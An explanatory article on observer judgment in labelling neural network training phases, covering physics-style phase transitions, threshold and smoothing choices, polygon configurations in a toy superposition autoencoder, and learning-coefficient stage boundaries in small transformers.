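# Observer judgment in dividing neural network training into phases

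## What a phase label claims and where judgment enters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. The training program starts with random weights. It computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss, and repeats. Each repetition is a step, and a run may last a few thousand steps or several million. The loss curve plots the loss against the step count. It usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

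The weights change at every step, so a training run traces a path, called its trajectory, through the space of all possible weight settings. Researchers also use "trajectory" for the path of any quantity they measure on the weights during training. They rarely save the whole trajectory. Instead, they study checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at chosen steps.

Many accounts of training divide it into phases, or stages, which are named stretches that supposedly differ in kind from those before and after. A boundary is the step where one phase ends and the next begins. Researchers also name configurations, which are particular arrangements of weights, regardless of when in training they occur. One example is the polygons that weight vectors form in a small, much-studied network. The training procedure itself is not divided into phases. Apart from scheduled changes in step size,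 the program does the same thing at step 10 as at step 10,000, so anyone who names a phase has to justify it. This raises the question of how much of the division comes from the network and how much from the person making it.

### Three claims in one label

A researcher who writes that a network "enters a new phase at step 1,000" may be asserting that something changed quickly, that the network was different in kind afterwards, and that the change should be dated to step 1,000 rather than 400 or 3,000. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one of them can be true when the others are false.

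Speed is the easiest to show, and it proves the least. The networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) are deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no nonlinear operation between them and therefore allow an exact formula for learning. The strength u of a learned association at time t is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting strength, s the final strength and τ a time constant. When u₀ is tiny, the curve lies almost flat for a long while and then climbs so fast that it looks like a switch from no learning to full learning. Yet one smooth equation covers the entire run, and nothing in it changes at the foot of the climb.

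An ability may appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally. Many components that each change slowly can also add up to a sharp change in the total. A boundary drawn from test scores and one drawn from the internals may therefore fall at different steps of the same run, without either being a mistake.

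Difference in kind is much harder to establish, partly because "kind" needs a definition before it can be tested. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) proposed an operational definition in which two checkpoints are in the same state, for a given disturbance and time span, if they respond alike when training is disturbed and then continues. Truong trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97, tripled the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) for 200 steps at each selected checkpoint, and compared the loss on unseen examples 500 steps after the checkpoint with that of an undisturbed copy. The responses were highly reproducible, with a reliability of 0.934 relative to the differences between checkpoints, so differences in response can be measured.

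Truong then tried to recognize the state from fifteen measurements of the weights, the internal representations and the optimizer. The measurements carried information about where a checkpoint stood within its own run. When he used them to pair checkpoints from different runs, they seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo trials, in which the relevant part of the measurements was shuffled between runs, did as well or better. The work covers only one task, one architecture and one type of disturbance, but it is still a reason for caution about the common habit of saying that two networks are both in "phase two" because their measurements are similar.

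### The physicist's phase transition and the looser one

Researchers took much of this vocabulary from physics, where a phase is a regime of stable, qualitatively uniform behavior, like that of liquid water. The experimenter varies a control parameter, such as temperature, and measures an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one regime and large in another. In a magnet, the order parameter is the average alignment of the atoms' magnetic moments. A phase transition is a point along the control parameter's range where some property of the system, or that property's rate of change, jumps.

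Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. In the standard theory, the probability of finding the order parameter at a value m is proportional to exp(−Λ·s(m)), where s(m) is a penalty assigned to that value and Λ grows with the size of the system. Suppose the penalties for two values of m differ by 0.01. With Λ at 100, the value with the lower penalty is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. With Λ at 10,000, it is about 10⁴³ times as probable. As the control parameter passes the point where the two penalties are equal, the odds shift from one value to the other, gradually in the small system and abruptly in the large one. The shift becomes a true discontinuity only as Λ goes to infinity.

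For everyday matter, the difference between a steep but smooth change and a true jump has no practical effect. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a bucket of water left outside in winter. Because the bucket holds a finite number of molecules, about 10²⁵, the water's properties change smoothly as it freezes, but so steeply that nobody could tell the change from a jump. But neural networks have far fewer components, and it is often unclear which of their dimensions should count as size.

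Some results about networks do meet the strict standard. Lavie and colleagues analyzed attention, the component with which a language model weighs the other words in its input, on the task of copying the preceding item in a sequence. In their theory, a network with the usual "softmax" form of attention jumps discontinuously to copying, at around 300 training examples in the case they plotted. A network with a simplified linear form first begins to average over the whole input, through a continuous but genuine transition. It then moves to copying through what physicists call a crossover, a rapid but smooth change that is not a transition. A crossover can produce a visible drop in the loss, and on a plot from a single experiment it may be hard to distinguish from a genuine transition.

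The control parameter in that theory is the number of training examples, not the number of steps. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022), it is the strength of regularization, a penalty on the weights. A transition exists where some derivative of the lowest achievable loss with respect to that strength is discontinuous. Results of this type compare networks trained under different settings, so they do not, on their own, place a boundary inside one run. It is easy to confuse the two kinds of change because many researchers use "learning curve" both for plots against the amount of training data and for plots against steps. For this reason, Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve "learning curve" for the former and "training curve" for the latter.

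Most writing on training uses "phase transition" in a looser sense. Barez and colleagues explicitly use the term for qualitative shifts in behavior or representations, without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous or simultaneous. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, would ask for more than a steep curve. He wants an order parameter linked to the mechanism, preferably one other than the score being explained, and a test of whether the change sharpens as the network or the data grows.

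Checking how an effect changes with model size can cast doubt on a phase label. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that connections between neurons first multiply and then thin out early in training, and classifies this as a continuous phase transition. The effect gradually fades in larger models. A physicist would expect it to strengthen, unless model size is the wrong counterpart to the size of a physical system.

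### The choices an analyst makes

Between a finished training run and a sentence about its phases lie at least seven decisions, roughly in this order.

1. **Metric.** This is the quantity computed from the network or its outputs. The transitions cataloged in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) appear variously in gradients, in the curvature of the loss, in the path of the weights and in the network's abilities, and nothing guarantees that they coincide. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a small model on Shakespeare and found a transition in its word statistics that was not apparent in the loss curve. As *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) records, researchers had until then picked their order parameters for networks by hand. Lavie and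 colleagues have since derived theirs from the symmetry of the copying task, though few practical tasks are so obliging.

2. **Spacing of checkpoints.** An event that begins and ends between two checkpoints leaves no shape to examine. For the Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists 154 checkpoints up to step 143,000, dense at the start and then 1,000 steps apart. The smaller transformers of *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) have 2,203 over 150,000 steps, some evenly spaced and some logarithmically, to catch both rapid early changes and slow later ones. According to *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), coarser sampling can move an estimated turning point by a few hundred steps. The order of events studied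 there, with the turning point ahead of the harder abilities, survived at every density tested.

3. **Time axis.** A linear axis gives each step equal width, and a logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase equal width. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024) a "phase transition" in loss against data size becomes visible on a log axis. Hong and Hong, wary of this dependence, looked for theirs on a linear one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) contains a more thorough check: the abrupt change reported there remained abrupt against the step count, the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had traveled. That is good evidence for the claim of speed.

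4. **Smoothing.** Measurements fluctuate from step to step, and analysts often average over neighboring steps before they look for a change. Wider averaging removes false boundaries and blurs or shifts real ones.

5. **Threshold.** This is a cutoff value that turns a continuous measurement into a label. Zhao calls it "a measurement choice" and notes that a move from 95% to 99% accuracy can alter the reported delay between a network's success on its training examples and its success on unseen ones.

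6. **Number of categories.** For linear attention, the theory of Lavie and colleagues contains one true transition and one crossover. Someone who counts true transitions gets two phases. Someone who counts attention patterns (input ignored, input averaged, preceding item copied) gets three.

7. **Name.** The event in *Self-organized learning* goes by "flourish-diminish transition", which describes a curve, and also by "connectivity phase transition", which asserts a kinship with freezing and magnetism. The measurements under the two names are identical.

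### One curve, several boundaries

An invented example shows what these choices can do when there is no noise and no dispute about the data. Suppose that a network's accuracy at step t is exactly

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log₁₀ t − 3) / 0.2)).

This is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, centered on step 1,000. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits the same type of curve to real data on the progress of AI agents that learn from an environment, though it measures time by interaction rather than by weight updates.

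If three analysts define the boundary as the step where accuracy reaches 10%, 50% and 90% respectively, they will report steps 364, 1,000 and about 2,750, even though all three have read the curve correctly.

Their charts may also make the same early learning look faster or slower. The rise from 10% to 90% takes roughly 2,390 steps. On a linear plot of a 5,000-step run, it fills about 48% of the width, and most people would call it gradual. If the run continues to a million steps, the same rise fills 0.24% of the width, about the thickness of the drawn line, and looks abrupt. On a logarithmic plot from step 1 to step 1,000,000, it fills about 15%.

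The steepest point of the curve, which an analyst might use as the boundary instead of a threshold, also depends on the axis. It is at step 1,000 when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of time, but at step 632, where accuracy is only 27%, when plotted against time itself. Averaging also moves the boundary. If each plotted value is the mean over the preceding 1,000 steps, the curve crosses 50% at about step 1,540 instead of step 1,000. If checkpoints are saved only every 5,000 steps, the recorded accuracy goes from zero at the start to 97% at the next checkpoint, so any boundary in between is a guess.

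How much the threshold matters depends on the shape of the curve, which an analyst can check. The deep linear networks described earlier also learn along an S-shaped curve, but theirs is S-shaped on a linear time axis. The table compares the invented curve with one of that type, which starts at one millionth of its final strength and is scaled in time so that both curves reach halfway at step 1,000.

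| Threshold | Step on the invented curve | Step on the linear-network curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 364 | 841 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2,750 | 1,159 |
| 95% | 3,880 | 1,213 |
| 99% | 8,300 | 1,333 |

On the invented curve, changing the threshold multiplies the boundary step by a fixed factor. The 90% step comes about 7.6 times as late as the 10% step wherever the center lies, so the gap in steps is wider in a slower run. On the linear-network curve, changing the threshold shifts the boundary by a fixed amount of time. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) derives the same behavior for a related linear network, where the chosen fraction contributes only a constant and the main part of the waiting time grows as the initial weights shrink. If those weights are small enough, even quite different cutoffs give boundaries that differ by only a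 small fraction of the elapsed time.

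## Naming polygon arrangements of weights in a small autoencoder

In the invented example, the curve was exact and only the analyst's choices moved the boundary. One small autoencoder comes close to this in practice. Researchers have proved which arrangements of its weights are special, but they still needed a rule for deciding which imperfect arrangements should get the same names.

### The network and its polygons

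An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used a very small one to study superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. A feature here is simply one number in the input. The network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W to get a shorter list of numbers. It then multiplies that list by the same matrix turned on its side, adds a list of biases b, and replaces negative results with zero:

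output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature has its own column of W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the compressed space. When two arrows point in similar directions, activity in one feature leaks into the reconstruction of the other and raises the loss, which here is the squared difference between input and output. If features are rarely active together, the leakage adds little to the loss, so more arrows can share the space. Negative biases help by cutting off small leaks.

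With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and two dimensions, the arrows formed a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite arrows, with the fifth arrow at zero. In larger networks, they calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. The values clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra, and features jumped from one value to another during training. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model. The clean two-dimensional shapes also partly reflect selection, because those models are hard to train and they fitted each one several times, keeping the solution with the lowest loss.

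Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the version with two dimensions and six features. They simplified the data so that each input has exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. This network has 18 adjustable numbers (two coordinates for each of six arrows, plus six biases), and the whole configuration fits in one small drawing.

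### What the mathematics settles

For data this simple, Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average loss over all possible inputs. They then looked for critical points, which are weight settings where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Training slows near these points. Regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if there are enough features and the arrows and biases have the right sizes. With six features, the main ones are as follows.

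| Configuration | Length of the polygon's arrows | Their biases | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (4-gon) | 1 | 0 | 0.1111 |
| Pentagon (5-gon) | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias (5-plus) | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon (6-gon) | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.0482 |

In the plain pentagon, the network ignores the sixth feature, whose bias can be any negative number. In the 5-plus, that bias is 1/12, the feature's average value, so the network always outputs that value for the feature. This lowers the loss a little.

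Chen and colleagues name each configuration by its number of corners (k), positive biases (σ), and large negative biases attached to the polygon's own arrows (φ). They have seen φ above zero only in squares. For six features, the scheme yields 18 families.

None of this depends on visual judgment, but Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found every critical point, so a sample might be near one that has no name. Members of the same family can also look different. In the pentagon family, the unused arrow can point in any direction and be up to about 0.53 long without affecting the loss, so a drawing with six visible arrows can still belong to that family.

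### A rule for imperfect polygons

Trained or randomly sampled weights never form an exact polygon, so Chen and colleagues named each arrangement using the convex hull of its six arrow tips, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around them. The number of corners in that outline is k, and the number of positive biases is σ. They left out φ because configurations with φ above zero have high loss and matter mainly when data are very scarce, which is outside the range of their experiments.

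The rule has no adjustable cutoff, but the geometry still sets a minimum length for an arrow's tip to count as a corner. If one arrow of a perfect hexagon shrinks while the other five stay fixed, its tip remains a corner until it crosses the line between its two neighbors' tips, at half its original length, or 0.66. If a sixth arrow grows midway between two arrows of a perfect pentagon, its tip becomes a corner only at a length of 0.95. A sixth arrow of length 0.8 therefore gives a hexagon or a pentagon depending on how the other five are spaced. The rule works well for the pentagon family, because an unused arrow of at most 0.53 cannot reach the edge.

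A larger weakness is that the rule returns a name for any arrangement. The statistician Cook (2025) explored the same example in *Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective*, using "tours", which are animated sequences of two-dimensional views of higher-dimensional data. The outlines in these views had three to six corners, and many were irregular in-between shapes. A count of five therefore shows only that the outline has five corners, not that the weights are near a regular pentagon.

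Sometimes the number in the name differs from the corner count. In the configuration named 4-minus, one of the square's four arrows has such a large negative bias that its output is always zero. Because that arrow has no effect, it can shrink almost to nothing, and the outline may then have only three corners. The "4" comes from the critical point's family, but under the hull rule the same weights would count as a three.

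### The switch from pentagon to hexagon

Chen and colleagues needed these labels for an experiment that varied the amount of data rather than the number of training steps. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of each possible weight setting after n examples is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × loss). They divide the space of weights into regions, one around each polygon, and ask which region holds the most probability as n grows. They call the regions "phases", a term they say they use "rather loosely". In the terms used here, the regions are configurations.

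The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant shared by all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large n,

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n + c,

where L is the loss at the polygon, λ is its local learning coefficient and c collects the remaining terms, which Chen and colleagues treat as constant.

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the weight settings near a critical point whose loss exceeds that point's by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume they fill shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A lower λ means that more of the surrounding settings are nearly as good. In well-behaved cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. A hexagon's only free movement is rotation, so the loss rises in 17 of its 18 directions and λ = 8.5.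 A pentagon can also rotate, and the two coordinates and the bias of its unused arrow are free too, which leaves 14 directions and gives λ = 7.

The pentagon thus has more room and the hexagon has the lower loss. Because nL grows in proportion to n and λ ln n grows much more slowly, the pentagon wins with little data and the hexagon with a lot. The two are equally probable when

nΔL + Δλ ln n + Δc = 0,

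where each Δ is the hexagon's value minus the pentagon's: ΔL = −0.02055, Δλ = 1.5 and Δc = 2.7535. At n = 601, the three terms are −12.351, 9.598 and 2.754, which cancel to within 0.001. The predicted switch is therefore at about 601 examples.

That figure looks more precise than it is. Chen and colleagues took Δc from their prior, which penalizes large weights and biases, and they acknowledge that the constant terms are poorly understood. If Δc were zero, the same equation would put the switch at about 445. The pentagon's constant is only a lower bound, because its unused bias can be any negative number, and a higher constant would make the switch earlier.

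To test the prediction, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample weight settings in proportion to their probability. For each n they generated ten datasets, kept 3,000 samples per dataset and labeled every sample with the hull rule. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. The change is gradual even according to the formula, which makes the pentagon about six times as probable as the hexagon at 500 examples and reverses that ratio at 700.

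### Checking the labels by eye

Chen and colleagues say that their method of choosing k is "not error-free", so they checked samples by eye. To save labor, they used t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbors tend to stay close. The distance they designed ignores rotation and the order of the arrows, so two hexagons turned to different angles count as similar. They then examined several samples from each cluster and, if the samples agreed, accepted the label for the whole cluster.

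At n = 1,000, the largest cluster consisted of hexagons and a smaller one of pentagons, some with a short sixth arrow. A few samples were 5-plus. Similar inspections at 500 and 700 confirmed that the dominant configuration had changed.

The check is more independent for k, the number of corners, than for σ. The distance between two samples does not depend on k by definition, but it includes a penalty for every bias whose sign differs between them, so it separates samples with different values of σ by design.

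Later work gives more reason for caution about the plots. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that a plot with clear clusters can come, point for point, from data whose clusters are barely separated, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE output unchanged. They also found that points far from everything else often end up inside a cluster. This matters more here, because the check was meant to catch samples unlike any known polygon, and a reader who opens only a few samples per cluster could miss one. In an experiment in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), t-SNE correctly separated two groups of points on a 20-dimensional sphere but lost the structure inside each group. Closeness within the hexagon cluster therefore doesn't show how regular a hexagon is.

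Chen and colleagues looked at the sampled weights as well as the dots, so they would probably have noticed a systematic error affecting a large part of a cluster. Measuring the distance from every sample to the nearest perfect polygon would have removed the need to rely on the plot, but someone would still have had to choose a cutoff distance.

For n below 400, they advise against reading much into the labels. With so little data, probability spreads over weights far from any critical point, so many samples fall near the border between two regions or resemble no known polygon. High-loss squares, which the rule was not designed to recognize, also become more common. Because the free energy formula is an approximation for large n, both the theory and the labels become unreliable when n is small, and a match between them there is weak evidence for either.

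They also changed the rule when they repeated the experiment with four and five features. A perfect square has four biases of exactly zero, so the slightest disturbance makes some of them positive and the count σ becomes meaningless. With four features, they dropped σ altogether. With five, they accepted a four-cornered sample as a 4-plus only if any positive bias belonged to an arrow shorter than 0.5, halfway between the lengths of used and unused arrows in the perfect version. Both changes are sensible, but they were guided by theory about which squares exist, so the labels are not a fully independent test of that theory. The six-feature experiment kept the original rule even though its squares have the same zero biases, which makes its split between 4-gons and 4-plus-gons doubtful.

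Squares are also difficult to treat mathematically because the loss formula changes form exactly at the square. In the five-feature network, the square's local learning coefficient is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. With these values, the equation above gives a switch from square to pentagon somewhere between about 186 and 383 examples.

### What mislabeling would change

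The critical points, their losses and the exact coefficients for the pentagon, 5-plus and hexagon don't involve sampled weights, so labeling errors cannot affect them.

The switch near 600 is also fairly robust to labeling errors. Suppose the rule labels 10% of pentagons as hexagons and never makes the opposite mistake. The two shares would then appear equal when hexagons were only 80% as common as pentagons. According to the formula, this would place the switch about 12 examples too early. With 30% of pentagons mislabeled, the shift would be about 51 examples. Equal error rates in both directions would not move the switch. To move it by 100 examples, the rule would have to mislabel about 40% of one configuration and none of the other, and visual inspection would very likely catch that.

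Claims about rare configurations are much less reliable. If 2% of samples were truly 5-plus and the rule mislabeled 2% of the other samples as 5-plus, about half the reported 5-plus samples would be wrong. The same problem affects the shares of the various squares at small n.

The proportions of each arrangement can be wrong even when the labels are correct. At n = 4,000, most of the sampling chains started near a 5-plus and rarely left it, so the proportions mainly reflected where the chains started. Chen and colleagues did not find this problem in the runs behind their main result.

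Chen and colleagues also trained the network in the ordinary way. In 400 runs from varied starting points, the loss tended to settle on plateaus at the values computed for known critical points. This finding would hold even if the hull rule were faulty, because a plateau's height can be compared directly with the calculated loss. Deciding what counts as a transition takes more judgment. They count one when a run is "near" one critical point and later near another. They give a visible plateau as an example of nearness but set no numerical cutoff.

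None of the training runs showed the switch from pentagon to hexagon. The best-supported boundary in the study therefore separates small datasets from large ones, rather than one phase of a training run from another. Chen and colleagues propose that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart. Most of the transitions they saw involve squares, whose coefficients they had to estimate by sampling, and they call their analysis of two transitions inconclusive. The estimated coefficient did rise at each transition, so later researchers have used it to place stage boundaries in larger networks.

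### Other ways to sort the same weights

A classifier can also compare networks' outputs instead of how their weights look. Neubauer and Assis trained the six-feature network about 4,000 times on data ranging from sparse to dense. They fed each trained network all 64 possible inputs of zeros and ones and grouped networks with similar outputs. They describe the grouping at an intermediate density, where the clusters differed mainly in the number of negative biases, not the number of corners. They still used some judgment, because they picked a representative of each main cluster by hand.

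Their work also shows that different solutions can share one shape name. On their data the best sparse solution is a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1, which differs from the hexagon in the table above. If a single feature is 1, this network outputs 2 − 1 = 1 for that feature and 1 − 1 = 0 for its neighbors, a perfect reconstruction. If the feature is 0.5, as it can be in the data of Chen and colleagues, the output is zero. Chen told Neubauer and Assis that the original study had left this hexagon unclassified because the loss formula changes form at that solution, as it does at the squares.

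Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use algebra instead of visual recognition to identify the shapes. They calculate the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which measure how far the arrows together extend in each direction. If the features together use up all the available dimensions, every feature belongs to exactly one group of directions that share an eigenvalue, and the arrows in each group are evenly balanced. The researchers can then identify the shape from the pattern of overlaps between arrows. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, the features came close to using up all the available dimensions.

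This removes the need to look at drawings, which is useful in networks with hundreds of dimensions. It helps less with the polygons of Chen and colleagues, because every regular polygon in a plane has two equal eigenvalues (about 3.42 for the pentagon and 5.23 for the hexagon), so balance alone does not distinguish one from another. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that balance fixes the shape only for simplices, such as triangles and tetrahedra, and that other shapes also require comparing overlaps. Their theorems also describe exact symmetry. For a slightly irregular sample, an analyst would have to choose how much deviation to tolerate, and that tolerance would serve the same purpose as the cutoff implicit in the hull rule.

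Correctly identifying a shape does not establish what caused it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) compares arrangements that look similar. In one, features for the months are arranged according to which of them tend to be active together. In another, a pattern appears although the inputs are uncorrelated, apparently because the task requires it. To distinguish these cases, the paper proposes checking whether the geometry matches the features' actual co-activation. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the shapes also depend on how researchers train the network. The ReLU network forms several small polytopes (the general term for polygons, polyhedra and their higher-dimensional relatives), while a network trained with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block. Correlated data can also produce clusters and cycles.

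## Placing stage boundaries in the training of small transformers

Chen and colleagues could compare each training run with a list of known polygons. No such list exists for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so anyone dividing its training into stages has to find the boundaries in some measured curve. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024, revised 2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues placed boundaries in the training of two small transformers using the estimated local learning coefficient, which had risen at each transition in the autoencoder.

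Both transformers acquire in-context learning, the ability to improve predictions by using earlier parts of the input, with no change to the weights. The larger has two attention-only layers and about 3 million weights, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The smaller has about 50,000 weights and does linear regression. It is given pairs of x and y that follow a linear rule plus noise, and has to predict y for a new x. The rule differs from one input to the next, so the network must infer it from the pairs.

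### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for networks of this size. Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much worse they perform:

estimate = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint).

They sample weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the checkpoint).

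The product nβ sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and γ sets how tightly the samples stay near the checkpoint.

A single direction in weight space shows why this works. Suppose that γ is zero and the loss rises as a·w² at distance w from the checkpoint. The samples then have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ), so the direction adds exactly 1/2 to the estimate for any value of a, as in the counts for the pentagon and hexagon. If the loss rises as w⁴ instead, the direction adds only 1/4, so its contribution depends only on the power of w.

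In practice γ has to be above zero, or the samples would wander off to unrelated weights. The contribution of the a·w² direction then becomes

½ × a / (a + γ/(2nβ)),

which is only 1/4 when a = γ/(2nβ). Shallow directions now count for less than steep ones, so the estimate depends partly on steepness after all, and the analyst's settings determine how much.

The sampling is a random walk, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, that starts at the checkpoint. Each step combines a push toward lower loss, a pull back toward the checkpoint and random noise. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. For the regression model, they ran 10 walks of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each.

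Tuning these walks takes judgment. The estimates diverge if the steps are too large and never settle if they are too small. If γ is too small, a walk can move to weights with lower loss and produce a negative estimate. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the running estimates for a grid of settings, picked ones that avoided these problems, and tested them at other checkpoints, because settings that work late in training may fail earlier. Several other choices mattered little. Changing the batch size had a negligible effect, and a version of the loss that fits the theory more strictly left the checkpoints in the same order.

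The coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints during training are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still get stable estimates if γ is large enough, and they regard the reason as an open problem. The curve is therefore repeatable, but its meaning in the middle of training is still uncertain.

### From a curve to a boundary

Once they have the estimates, the procedure is short.

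1. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats nearby points as related and averages out some of the noise.
2. Calculate the slope of that curve against the logarithm of the step count. Hoogland and colleagues use the logarithm because the coefficient changes more slowly as training goes on.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero.
4. Where the curve flattens without turning around, the slope may never reach exactly zero. Mark a boundary at the flattest point if the slope there is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

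Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of time or its logarithm, and the tolerance. They say that once these are fixed, the procedure finds the stages "without further human judgment". That is true, so another researcher can reproduce the boundaries with the same settings, but it doesn't determine which settings to use. The list also covers only choices made after the sampling has produced a curve, so it leaves out γ and the other settings of the random walks.

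With their settings, each model has five stages. The table gives the net change in loss and in the estimated coefficient over each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Loss | Coefficient | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common short sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
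| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning appear |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts the average answer, ignoring the context |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning appears |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; some weights collapse |
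| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continue and spread |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

The signs in the fourth column show which boundaries depend on the tolerance. At steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and at 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model, the curve switches between rising and falling, so its slope must pass through zero and no tolerance is needed. At the other four boundaries, the curve moves in the same direction before and after. They exist only because the curve flattened enough to meet the tolerance, and a stricter one could remove them.

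For a given fitted curve, the choice of time axis matters only for those four, since a slope of zero is zero on either axis. In the regression model, the coefficient changed about 27 times as fast in the second stage as in the third when measured per step, but less than four times as fast when measured per doubling of the step count. A per-step tolerance that suited the early stages would make nearly all of late training look flat.

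Smoothing is the main threat to the third language stage, which lasts only 2,000 steps. The coefficient falls by just 1.57 during this stage, after rising by almost 49. A smoother fit could turn the dip into a single flat spot, leaving one boundary instead of two.

### Matching the stages to changes in the network

A boundary drawn from one curve is weak evidence of a distinct stage unless something else changes at the same point in training. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes both in the networks' predictions and in how the networks compute them.

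The boundary at step 900 has some of the best support. Until then, the language model's predictions approach the frequencies with which one token follows another, and they match most closely at the boundary. Hoogland and colleagues also set the model's position signals, which encode where each token stands in the text, to zero. This made no visible difference to the loss before step 900, but afterwards the loss with and without the signals diverged, so the model had begun to rely on them. The boundary depends on the tolerance, but two measurements that don't involve the coefficient also change there.

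In the regression model, the first stage ends at about the time the network has learned to answer zero for everything, which is the best guess that ignores the context. The average squared prediction reaches its minimum slightly after this boundary. The network develops in-context learning during the second stage, which ends at step 40,000. Both boundaries are clearly visible in the loss curve, so they do not depend on the coefficient alone.

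The boundary at step 126,000 is harder to tie to an event. Across the third and fourth regression stages, the network improves on typical inputs and gets worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile, many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales internal signals, go to zero. In the fourth stage, this collapse spreads to earlier layers. An observer with only these measurements might well have treated the two stages as one.

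Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of either model, and they do not claim that their list of changes is complete. They write that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behavior. A stricter test would check how often randomly placed boundaries matched such changes equally well, because with enough measurements something will be changing in almost any stretch of training.

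The three stages in which the coefficient falls have no good theoretical explanation yet. The trade-off between loss and coefficient seen in the autoencoder explains only the rises. A fall at nearly constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theory of these stages an open problem. In the regression model, the collapse of weights partly explains the fall, because if the output no longer depends on many of the weights, changing them does not raise the loss.

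### One phase change or two stages

The third and fourth language stages divide the formation of induction heads, which researchers had treated as a single event. An attention head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. For example, if the name "Dursley" has already appeared in a text, split into "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head helps the model predict "urs" when "D" appears again.

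In the two-layer model, this takes two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information to each token about the one before it. An induction head in the second layer can then attend to a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position.

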